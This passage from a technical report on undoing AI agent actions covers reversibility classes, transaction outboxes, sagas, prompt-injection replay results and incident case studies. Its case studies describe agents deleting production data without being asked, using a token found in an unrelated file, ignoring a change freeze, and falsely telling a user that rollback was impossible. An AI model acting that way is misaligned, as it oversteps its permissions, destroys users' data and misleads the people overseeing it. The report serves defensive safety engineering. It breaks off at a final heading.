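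The soft reset also failed when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two branches. While a merge is pending, Git keeps a record of which branch is being merged in. The reset restored the branch label, the queue and the files, but not this record. A programmer who then commits again gets the combined files without the link to the other branch. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled `git_commit` restorable and treat this result as an exception.

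In one SQLite trial, the agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact state before the agent acted, but destroyed the row. In another trial, the agent changed one row and somebody else then changed a different one. The undo restored the old value only if the agent's row still held the value the agent had written. It removed the mistake and kept the other person's change, so the database did not match its starting state.

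An automatic check that compares the database with its starting state would therefore pass the undo that lost data and fail the one that worked. A sound check has to test separately whether the agent's effect is gone and whether everyone else's work is still there.

The more data a rollback covers, the more likely it is to erase changes made since the agent's mistake. Suppose staff at the online shop change each order record about once a day, at random times, and nobody notices the mistake for six hours. The chance that someone has changed a given record by then is 1 − e^(−6/24), or about 22%, so restoring that record alone will usually work. A table of 1,000 such records will have had about 250 later changes, and reloading the whole table erases all of them. The shop may keep its snapshots for a week, but it may have only minutes to restore the whole table from one without losing later changes.

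A guard that refuses to overwrite later work protects that work but leaves the mistake in place until a person fixes it. In Perrow's terms, the slack comes from that person's time rather than from the guard.

These trials used small files and databases made for the purpose, and the researchers picked the scenarios to test particular claims, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often. The edits came one after another, so the trials did not test what happens if a colleague saves a change between the guard's check and the undo.

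### Stopping actions for approval

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether their classes would stop the right actions. They took 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and worked out where each of several rules would have paused the agent to ask a person. The runs came from two benchmarks, AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection (an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads), and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

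The attacker's instructions were present in 949 runs and succeeded in 47. In 29 of those 47, the researchers could identify the action that carried out the attack. The other 1,209 runs were harmless, and the agent completed its task in 770 of them.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in harmless runs | Completed harmless runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
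| Simple read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| The same, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The session guard also classifies calls by what the agent did earlier in the session. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the owner has approved the destination. Visiting a web page counts as such a call, because an agent can put stolen data into the address it requests.

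The reversibility classes stopped 11 more attacks than the simple rule, all because of this treatment of web visits. Without it, they stopped 18 attacks, the same as the simple rule, and asked for approval only four fewer times in 1,209 runs. The replay therefore supports watching where data can leak, but gives little reason to think that finer grades of reversibility improve on asking before every change.

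Saving copies in advance would also have removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests. Of 59 calls that added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for a private saved copy, and only one of those was in a harmless run.

Nobody paused these agents. The replay kept counting after each point where a rule would have stopped the run, and it cannot show whether a person would have approved or refused the attack. It leaves out the 18 successful attacks that the researchers could not tie to one action. The registry's 536 tools do not include those in the two benchmarks, so the researchers had to classify another 106 tools themselves.

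### POLAR and the reversibility ratio

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to undo each call just before it is made, rather than labelling tools in advance. A person first writes down how the actions in one domain relate. For example, an agent can compensate for changing a flight by changing it back and paying the difference in fare. When an agent proposes a call, the program searches these relations for a sequence of actions that would undo it, and checks any conditions against the current bookings.

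Each step in that sequence gets a score between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the relation.
- An action that can undo itself under some condition also scores w if the condition holds, and 0 if it does not.
- A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for costs such as a cancellation fee.
- Using up something that nobody can replace, or sending something outside the system, scores 0.

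The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR refuses the call if the score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.9, a compensation with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.15 scores 0.765 and fails.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on the three τ²-bench domains, making 150 attempts for each combination of model and domain. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks it raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered those of the two strongest. On retail tasks it cut the score of GPT-OSS-120B from 0.455 to 0.213. It blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, although customers often have good reason to ask for these actions, even if they can't be undone.

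Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for an inverse. One variant of POLAR could not find a way to undo any airline change, so it refused nearly all of them, yet it gained 0.087, against 0.080 for the full version. The figures come from separate runs and their margins of error overlap, so the experiment does not show that the search does better than refusing nearly every change. POLAR also never runs the inverse it finds, so a sequence that passes may still fail when it is needed.

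Zhai and colleagues rate a whole task by its reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that either change nothing or are exactly reversible. With the registry's draft labels, the ratio is 364 of 536, or 68%. It is high mainly because 333 of the tools change nothing.

They also use the ratio, which they write as ρ, to predict that a run of n steps will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. This follows only if the tools that take such actions make up at least as large a share of the agent's calls as of its tool list. An agent at the shop might have four tools, to look up an order, read the returns policy, draft a reply and pay a supplier. Its ratio is 0.75, so the formula predicts an average of at least five such actions in twenty steps, but the agent may pay one supplier and spend the other nineteen steps reading and drafting.

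Their experiment supports the ratio only in part. They measured how far an agent that received new instructions midway fell short of one that had them from the start, on a quality scale of 1 to 5. The gap was 0.19 points at a ratio of 1, when no action was costly to undo. At ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 it was 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44. Having some costly tools therefore made a difference, but having more of them did not make the gap larger. (The paper's text gives 0.87 for the lowest ratio, which does not match the scores in its own table.)

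The three measures also treat the same actions differently:

| | What it rates | Compensable actions | A sent e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi's registry | One tool, with rules for its inputs | Have their own class | Irreversible |
| POLAR | One call in the current state | Lower the score | Irreversible |
| Reversibility ratio | All the tools for one task | Count the same as irreversible ones | Compensable, by sending a correction |

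POLAR's unit is closest to the single action, the level at which coupling varies. But POLAR needs a person to write down the relations for every new domain, whereas a registry can cover many servers and the ratio is quick to calculate.

### Why the protocol's hints cannot express compensation

Registries like this one would be less necessary if tools came with a description of how to undo them. The Model Context Protocol does let a server's author attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The table shows how an author could fill them in for two imaginary hotel-booking tools. Guests can cancel bookings made with the first tool within 24 hours for a small fee, while bookings made with the second are final.

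| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Default | Cancellable booking | Final booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | No | No |
| Destructive | It may delete or overwrite things, and not only add them | Yes | No | No |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | No | No |
| Open-world | It deals with outside parties | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two tools get identical hints, although a mistake with one costs a small fee and a mistake with the other costs the whole price of the room. Even combined, the four hints cannot give the name of a cancelling tool, its cost or its deadline. The idempotent hint covers whether a call is safe to repeat, not whether it can be undone. For example, deleting the same file twice has no more effect than deleting it once, but the file is still gone.

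To measure what this leaves out, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0 and open-world tools R4. Of the rest, tools that only add things became R1 and destructive ones R3. No tool could become R2. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 (24.5%) got a different class from the one in the registry. The translation misclassified all 13 compensable tools in the comparison, rating 11 as irreversible and two as restorable.

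For 61 tools, using the hints instead of the registry's labels would have changed whether an agent needed approval. Twenty would have needed approval only under the registry's labels, and 41 only under the hints. Because the registry's labels are drafts, these 61 differences are not a count of errors in the hints.

Hints can also be missing or false, which a better vocabulary would not fix. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, many servers provide none, and a dishonest author can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. The protocol therefore requires clients, the programs that connect a model to its tools, to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

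The post lists five proposals for new hints or related features, on subjects such as secrets, trust and unsafe output. The charter of the Model Context Protocol interest group on tool hints still lists the same four hints as the current set. It leaves open whether the protocol should have a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary.

A company that runs both the agent and the server does not have to wait for the outcome. It could record a cancelling tool, a fee and a deadline in the protocol's free-form field, although clients made by others would ignore them. For everyone else, the post suggests that a hint should still be useful when some servers get it wrong. A cancellation deadline would struggle to meet that standard. If a client skips the approval step because a server wrongly lists a booking as cancellable for 24 hours, the user has no chance to approve the booking and no way to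 cancel it.

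## Holding outward actions back until the whole task is checked

More than half of the registry's tools that change anything are irreversible, so an agent's owner can often stop a mistake only before the action happens. A program can give the owner more time by postponing the action. Databases do something similar with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to everything an agent does in one task, including its commands, file edits and messages to other people.

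### From the first tool call to the commit

Chen and colleagues use the example of an agent investigating a server failure to show why approving one action at a time is not enough. The agent reads the server's logs, which contain an API key (a password that one program uses to access another). It summarizes the errors, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message for the on-call team's Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but because the summary is based on logs that contain the key, the message may reveal the key to everyone in the channel.

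Cordon is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and treats the whole task as one transaction.

1. When the agent calls a tool, Cordon assigns the call to the current task. If a tool cannot describe what it will change, Cordon either refuses the call or records that it fell outside the system's protection.
2. Cordon applies file edits, deletions and the effects of shell commands to a shadow copy. The agent sees its own edits when it reads a file again, but the real files stay as they were.
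3. Outward actions, such as messages, go into an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the permission it needs and whether it has left.
4. Cordon notes which earlier results each new result, edit or message draws on. A summary of the logs therefore keeps its link to the logs, even if it no longer contains the text of the key.
5. At the end, Cordon checks the whole record against a set of rules.
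6. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both. If an action needs a person's approval, it stays in the outbox until the person answers.

One rule blocks data derived from a secret from reaching an unauthorized destination, which would stop the Slack message. Another keeps untrusted material from justifying a change to a sensitive file. An approval covers only one action and one destination, for a limited time.

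Cordon can make all the file changes take effect together, even if the computer crashes, because it records them before making them. It can't do this for outward actions, which are sent separately and may fail separately. Commands normally have no network access, but a tool that declares a need for it can connect to approved addresses, and Cordon logs the traffic. Requests sent this way go out during the task, not at the end.

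A task under Cordon is loosely coupled until its outward actions are released, because it can wait and any mistake stays in the shadow copy. Once released, an outward action is as hard to undo as it would have been without Cordon. Like other designed buffers, the outbox helps only against failures that a rule or an approver detects.

### What the evaluation measured

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as writing to sensitive files, sending out secrets and deleting many files at once. They ran the workflows with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a commercial agent product.

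| | Stopped before the harm | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Existing kinds of defence | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, a setup note instructed the agent to run a routine-looking helper command that added a line to the remote login settings. A defence that checked only the tool request found nothing unusual, but Cordon detected the edit in the shadow copy and blocked it. In another workflow, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work but would have deleted more files than Cordon's limit permits.

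The perfect score mainly shows that the rules cover the risks they were meant for. The same researchers designed the workflows and the rules, and they used their own adapters to imitate the existing defences instead of testing the actual products. An action can also count as stopped when Cordon only asked a person about it. In one setting the approver agreed to every request, so a careless approver could still let the harm through.

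The overhead depended on what the approver did. Times are averages per workflow and include the wait for approval. The other columns are totals for all 45 workflows.

| Setting | Time | Model calls | Tokens | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.6 s | 162 | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Cordon, approver agrees | 31.4 s | 119 | 1.36 million | 45 |
| Cordon, approver refuses | 23.6 s | 125 | 1.42 million | 36 |
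| Cordon, mixed answers | 31.1 s | 127 | 1.45 million | 40 |

Excluding time spent waiting for approval, runs with Cordon were about a quarter faster than runs without it, and Cordon's own work took up 22 to 23% of the running time. Much of the time saved came from cutting dangerous runs short, so the result is weak evidence of any speedup on harmless tasks.

The harmless tasks came from two existing benchmarks. On a subset of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without, a difference that Chen and colleagues treat as noise. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, it completed every task both with and without Cordon. Chen and colleagues report success rates for these tasks, but not how often Cordon interrupted the tasks for approval.

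Chen and colleagues also compared Cordon's rollback with Git commands in 15 trials, using failed runs that were the same each time.

| Method | Rollback alone | Failed step, rollback and check | Leftover file differences | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
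| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore and Git reset left untracked files behind. Removing those files as well fixed every case except one, where the agent had changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is quick because it does most of the work beforehand, but its total time was the longest of the four.

### Sagas: act first, compensate later

In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a different approach for long transactions, which can block everyone else who needs the same data. They split the transaction into a saga, a series of smaller steps T1 to Tn, each of which becomes final as soon as it finishes. Each step has a compensation, C1 to Cn. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. If the fourth of five steps fails, for example, the full sequence is T1, T2, T3, C3,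 C2, C1. Step 4 needs no compensation because it never took effect.

A saga gives up isolation, the guarantee that nobody else sees a transaction's changes before the transaction finishes. Suppose a saga books the last room in a hotel and cancels the booking an hour later. The cancellation frees the room, but a guest turned away during that hour has gone elsewhere. This breaks the recoverability condition that no outsider has acted on the change.

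*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the method to groups of AI agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000, with five bookings: a flight, a hotel, a train, another hotel and the flight home. The system books only after models have planned the trip and the user has approved the plan. If the flight home is unavailable, the system cancels the other four bookings in reverse order, paying whatever fee each company charges, and replans the affected part.

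The system keeps a log outside the model of what it did, how to reverse each step, and which steps depend on which. The log is needed because a model that loses track of past actions can't identify which ones to cancel. DeepSeek R1 lost track in one of Chang and Geng's experiments, where a traffic accident at one o'clock delayed friends travelling to a wedding. Its new plan sent a driver to the airport after one o'clock, although under the original plan he had already arrived there at 12:40.

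These experiments consist of four planning problems about a family dinner and a wedding, run with older models, and they compare individual schedules without giving success rates. They do not test compensation itself, because no system had to cancel a real or simulated booking. Chang and Geng also list isolation among the system's guarantees, although they write in their abstract that the system relaxes it, as a saga must.

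GoEX, a 2024 design for running agents, also let the agent act before a person judged the result. Its safeguards were an undo function and limits on the possible damage.

*Planarian* prepares the compensations automatically, so far only for databases. A program in front of the database turns each change into three statements that run as one transaction. They save the rows about to change, make the change, and record which rows it affected. A rollback puts the saved rows back and deletes the added ones, starting with the latest change, and then restores the agent's files and processes. On system and database administration tasks, this added 1 to 3% to completion time.

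Planarian refuses any call it cannot prepare to compensate. Under the same rule, an agent could not send an e-mail. The design also assumes that nobody else changes the agent's part of the database. If someone else does, restoring a saved row could erase their later changes.

### One trip, both methods

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to visit a supplier and asks an agent to book a flight and a room, enter the trip in the shared staff calendar, and e-mail the supplier to confirm the date. The prices in this example are invented.

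| Step | Can it wait for a final check? | What can the agent do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, $400 | Yes, if seats remain | Cancel for an $80 fee |
| Room, $200 | Yes, if rooms remain | Cancel for a $20 fee |
| Calendar entry | Yes | Delete it at no cost |
| Confirmation to the supplier | Yes, unless another step needs the reply | Send a correction |

Suppose the agent misreads the date and a final check catches the mistake. With a saga, all four steps have already happened. The agent sends the supplier a correction, deletes the calendar entry and cancels both bookings for $100 in total. By then the supplier may have rearranged other meetings. If the four actions were still waiting in an outbox, the owner could drop them at no cost.

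However, Cordon's rules alone would probably miss a wrong date, because the error leaks no secret and exceeds no permission. A person, or a separate program that compares the date with the supplier's letter, would have to notice it, and Cordon only ensures that there is still time to do so.

Holding actions back helps less when the failure comes from outside. If the hotel is full, a saga books the flight, fails to get a room, and cancels the flight for $80. With an outbox, the airline still accepts and the hotel still refuses when the bookings are released, and somebody has to cancel the flight. The agent could check for available rooms beforehand, but the last one may go while the bookings wait for approval. Booking the room first is cheaper, because a full hotel then costs nothing and a full flight costs only the $20 for cancelling the room.

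An outbox that releases several actions therefore needs a saga too. Holding actions back can also cost more than using a saga alone. If the agent gets the date wrong on one trip in twenty and each mistake costs $100 in cancellations, a saga loses $5 per trip on average. If the check takes until the next morning and fares rise by $12 on average overnight, waiting costs more. The owner could book the flight and room immediately and hold back only the e-mail and the calendar entry, since delaying those costs nothing. A wrong date would still cost $100, but the supplier would not receive it.

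### Actions that cannot wait

An action cannot wait if a later step needs its answer. Suppose the supplier has to reply with the meeting time before the agent can choose a flight. The agent then cannot hold the confirmation back, and cannot undo it once it is sent. The same is true of a non-refundable flight if the agent needs to know which flight it got before deciding how many nights to book. In Perrow's terms, the order of the steps is fixed.

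If the waiting e-mail needs only the flight's booking number, a program could insert the number when it releases the e-mail. Holding actions back is harder when the agent has to decide something based on the answer to a held request. The agent can usually look up information at once, although even a web request can carry stolen data out.

The owner can also divide the task. The agent prepares everything up to the message, the message is sent once that work passes a check, and a new transaction starts when the reply arrives. But if a mistake in the first half is only discovered during the second, the message has already been sent. The more replies a task needs, the more often the agent has to send something before the task is finished. In the extreme case, the owner has to approve one action at a time, which Cordon was designed to improve on.

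None of these papers reports how common such tasks are. Chen and colleagues do not discuss tasks in which a later step needs the answer to a held action. Yet their customer-service benchmark includes such steps, since an agent that asks a customer a question cannot continue until the customer answers. The agent must have sent some messages before the conversation ended, and the researchers do not explain how Cordon handled them.

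*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. The proportion probably varies a lot by type of work. A coding agent in a container seldom needs an answer from outside, whereas negotiating, booking and customer support consist largely of reacting to other people's replies.

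The same study gives a reason to hold outward actions back when a task can wait. In most of the runs, the mistake that led to the failure came early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible about two-thirds of a run later. An agent that acts as it goes can keep acting on its mistake during that time.

In 72% of the study's runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A final check that reads only the agent's own summary would probably miss this evidence too. An AI model labelled the runs, and for most of them its labels were not compared with human labels. The tasks were mostly answering questions and writing programs.

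### What compensation takes for granted

Wang and colleagues also note that holding actions back works only if the actions can wait and the rules are good enough to catch the problem. They add that compensation, which "can itself fail", works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

The risk of a failed cancellation grows with the number of steps. Suppose the flight home from Cologne is unavailable, and each of the four cancellations independently has a 98% chance of working. The chance that all four succeed is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so about one failed trip in thirteen leaves the traveller with at least one unwanted booking. Somebody then has to notice it and call the company, and may have little time to do so if the free cancellation period ends that evening.

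Wang and colleagues compare eight systems and studies from 2026 on recovery for agents, including Cordon and Planarian. None removes the need to check with the outside service what happened to actions already sent. For actions that can't wait, they recommend a log of irreversible effects and services that recognize repeated requests, which is especially important for payments.

*Always-On Agents*, the June 2026 survey that calls rollback the rarest capability, found some form of it in 27 of 435 works (about 6%), compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only correct an agent's memory. The survey does not separately count systems that undo outside effects, but calls 27 "almost certainly an overcount" of them.

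The count covers a selection of research papers, not commercial products, and more recent systems such as Planarian would add to it. It may be so low partly because of how researchers test agents. According to the survey, benchmarks such as τ-bench check whether an action was correct but not whether a wrong one could be undone, so the ability to undo actions doesn't raise a system's score.

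## A deleted production database: PocketOS, April 2026

A service can delay a deletion on its own by hiding the data at once and erasing it later. In April 2026, Railway, which hosts software and databases for other businesses, already did this when customers deleted storage on its website. It did not do this for deletions made through its programming interface (API), which other programs use to send it commands. An AI agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted data through the API.

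### From a credential mismatch to a deleted volume

The agent was the one in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described it the next day:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one a service expected.
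2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the disk storage that a service uses. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program give commands, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to manage the web addresses of PocketOS's services.
4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. The API required no confirmation.
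5. The volume held the live data of PocketOS's customers. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. PocketOS restored its newest usable backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them.

Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records at Stripe (a payment company), calendars and confirmation e-mails. Nobody had kept these as backups, and Perrow treats buffers found by luck as a mark of loose coupling. But the records were incomplete and rebuilding from them was slow, and Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks. Stripe was still billing customers who had signed up in the previous three months, although their accounts were gone from the database.

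More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply, which was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. A model's explanation of its action can be plausible without matching what led to it. Railway's account confirms the command, the token and the deleted volume, so these facts don't depend on the reply.

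### Two accounts of the backups

Railway responded a few days later in a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on how the deletion happened but differ on what was left afterwards.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The command | One API call, with no confirmation | The same, and the API had no undo, while the website had a 48-hour one |
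| The token | Could do anything, and Railway offered no way to restrict it | Covered the whole account; narrower tokens existed, but the setup did not make the choice obvious |
| The backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it | Looked unavailable, because the deletion extended to them; Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer |
| The data | Three months lost | All recovered |

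Much of the difference comes from timing, since Crane wrote before the recovery and could judge only by what Railway showed him. Railway's documentation also said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane's later post confirms that the data came back, though only Railway says that all of it did.

Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used. PocketOS's own backups may have survived where PocketOS couldn't see them, or Railway may have used its disaster backups. Either way, PocketOS did not know the copy existed and could not access it. It spent the weekend working from old data while newer data was intact.

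The recovery must also have left PocketOS with two databases. One stopped at Friday's deletion, and the other began with the three-month-old backup and presumably contained the bookings that rental firms had entered since the deletion. Replacing the second database with Friday's copy would have erased those bookings. Neither account explains how PocketOS combined the two.

### What the staging environment left connected

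A staging environment protects the live system only if an agent working in staging cannot change the live system. Railway lets customers divide a project into environments, so that an action in one does not affect another. PocketOS had a staging environment, but Crane's token worked across his whole account, and the agent could read the file that held the token.

According to Abdelwahab, a customer can create a token for an account, a workspace (the projects of one team) or a single project, and can limit a project token to one environment. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the live volume. But Crane had made his token to manage web addresses, and if those belonged to the live service, he would have needed a token for the live environment. Even the narrowest such token could presumably have deleted the live volume, because these limits restrict where a token works, not what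 it can do there. Crane asks for limits on operations as well.

Written rules did not stop the agent either. The rules it quoted back to Crane included one against destructive Git commands that the user had not requested, and Crane says PocketOS's own project rules were explicit too. Such rules work only if the model follows them, whereas a token without permission to delete a volume blocks that deletion whatever the model does.

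A newer model made a similar mistake three months later. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live environment for the test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

### How to undo a deletion

Railway's main change after the incident was to extend soft deletion to the API. In a soft delete, the service hides the data and marks it as deleted, but erases it only after a set time. Until then, removing the mark quickly restores all the data. Railway now waits 48 hours however the command arrives, and it delays deleting backups too. Other companies had learned the need for soft deletes earlier, from incidents that didn't involve AI. After a mistaken mass deletion of customer data, the workplace software company Atlassian promised soft deletes across all its systems.

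Once the undo window closes, the owner needs a copy of the database to recover the data. Railway's customer guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes three kinds of copy.

A snapshot records the whole volume at one moment. Railway takes snapshots daily, weekly or monthly, as the customer chooses, and keeps them for six days, one month or three months respectively. Restoring a snapshot loses everything written since it was taken and removes any newer snapshots, so an owner who picks one that is too old cannot then try a later one.

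Point-in-time recovery can restore a database to a moment between snapshots. Postgres writes every change to a log before applying it to the tables. A program regularly copies this log to separate storage, along with an occasional full copy of the database. It can later load a full copy and reapply the logged changes up to a chosen moment, such as the second before a deletion. Railway keeps enough of this data to go back about four weeks. The customer has to turn on point-in-time recovery beforehand, because it can't reach further back than the first full copy.

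A logical dump is a file with the database's contents that the owner can load into Postgres anywhere, including at another company. It is only as recent as the last time somebody made one.

Suppose the online shop takes 20 orders an hour, day and night, and makes a snapshot at three every morning. At six in the evening an agent deletes every row in the order table but leaves the table in place, so new orders still arrive. Staff notice at nine. Restoring the snapshot leaves the live database without the last 18 hours of orders, 360 in all. The 300 placed before the deletion are lost, but the 60 placed after it are still on the old volume, which Railway detaches but keeps, and staff would have to copy them across.

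With point-in-time recovery, Railway builds a second database with the shop's data as it was just before six and leaves the live one running. Staff copy the deleted rows back into the live database, which still has the 60 later orders, so the shop loses nothing.

### Copies that share the fate of the original

None of these copies helps if the accident that destroys the original also destroys the copy. Suppose a database and its backup each have a 1% chance of being deleted by mistake in any year. If the deletions are independent, the chance of losing both in one year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the same command always deletes both, the chance is one in 100, the same as with no backup.

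Storing a backup on another disk is not enough to make its loss independent of the loss of the original data. An agent that holds a token for both disks can delete both, and a company that closes the customer's account may remove everything in it. PocketOS's backups depended on the volume they were meant to protect, and a single token could delete that volume. Railway's disaster backups were offsite and outside the customer's control, which kept them safe from the agent but meant that PocketOS had to wait for Railway.

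A replica that repeats every change within seconds is useful when a disk fails, but it repeats a deletion just as quickly. Snapshots can preserve damage too. After weeks of trying to recover a database, the Railway customer mycal2 complained in *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* that, according to Railway's latest explanation, the backups contained an already empty database. Old snapshots expire on schedule, so someone has to notice a loss before the last good one expires.

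The University of Michigan's *Container Service*, which hosts software for the university, treats recovery from a disaster, such as the loss of a data center, as a separate need from recovery from an unintended deletion. It used to let project owners choose whether to have backups, but since July 2026 it has backed up every project.

Railway's guide also advises customers to restore a dump into a spare database as a test, and to record how long the restore took and how old the dump was. The first is the time to restore in the recoverability test, and the second shows how much recent work a real restore would lose.

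### An undo covers one layer

After the PocketOS recovery, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked the company for help in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. About 20 minutes earlier, a `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` command had deleted a named group of tables and everything that depended on them. The database held the bookings, customers and financial records of a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada. It is unclear from the thread whether an AI agent ran the command.

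The customer had no backups in Railway's dashboard but had read Abdelwahab's post about offsite disaster backups, and asked Railway to check them. Railway replied that the two cases were "very different scenarios". In the PocketOS case, the agent had deleted the volume, which Railway manages and protects with snapshots. In this customer's case, the volume was intact and the database, working normally, had carried out a valid command. Railway could not reverse individual commands.

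So the new 48-hour window would not have helped, although the business lost its database tables just as PocketOS had. The hosting company considers a volume healthy even if the database on it has been emptied. The table shows what protection each of Railway's safeguards offers against the two accidents, according to Abdelwahab and Railway's guide.

| Safeguard | Someone deletes the volume | Someone deletes tables inside the database | What comes back |
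|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour soft delete | Works | Does not apply | Everything up to the deletion |
| Snapshots of the volume | Go with the volume | Work, if the customer switched them on | Everything up to the last snapshot |
| Point-in-time recovery | Customers should not rely on it | Works, if switched on beforehand | Everything up to a chosen moment |
| Dump stored elsewhere | Works | Works | Everything up to the last dump |

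The guide says that only dumps stored outside the project survive the deletion of a project or volume. It mentions neither the 48-hour window nor the disaster backups that Abdelwahab described, so a cautious customer would not rely on them.

docrocket-mad still had the database's files, saved before anyone restarted it, and was trying to reconstruct the tables by decoding the change log. The log exists so that Postgres can recover from a crash, and nobody had archived it for this purpose. The thread ends before the outcome. In closing it, the customer suggested that Railway ship its Postgres setup with a safeguard against destructive commands or an automatic dump to outside storage.

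Data can also survive but be unusable for a while. *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026) reports that during recovery from an outage at Railway in May, the company's own AI agent attached an empty volume in place of the one holding the customer's database. About a week into the outage, Railway confirmed that the data was still on the original volume. The problem was a damaged change log. Railway advised making a backup before attempting a repair, but the customer's cheaper plan did not include backups. A small business can lose customers while it waits a week for support, even if all its data is eventually recovered.

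### Replit: the agent said that rollback was impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, an app-building service whose checkpoints can include databases. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a freeze on changes and that the agent later output an admission that it had run commands without permission. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent deleted live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

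When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, according to his posts quoted by LatestLY (2025). He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. According to Replit's description, quoted by The Stack (2025), a rollback reverses database changes and the user's own edits, so Lemkin would have lost any work he had done since the checkpoint.

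PocketOS's backups looked unavailable and Lemkin supposedly had no rollback, but the data survived in both cases. An owner who believes the data is gone may stop looking for it, or may overwrite the surviving copy while trying to repair the damage. An agent's statement about what it can undo comes from the same model that made the mistake, so it is unreliable until someone checks the documentation or tries the undo on a copy.

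For this reason, Jack Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that an agent should not be in charge of repairing its own damage. He compares Lemkin's case with one involving Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it searched for the files in the folder that had never existed. An agent that is wrong about the state of the system will plan its repair from the same wrong information. Vanlightly therefore recommends safeguards that do not depend on the agent, such as read-only backups and logs that a person can work from.

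Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete live data. According to NDTV (2025), Replit began separating development databases from live ones after the incident. Nine months later, PocketOS's token bypassed this kind of separation on another company's platform.

### The Challenge Sverige: the backup failed

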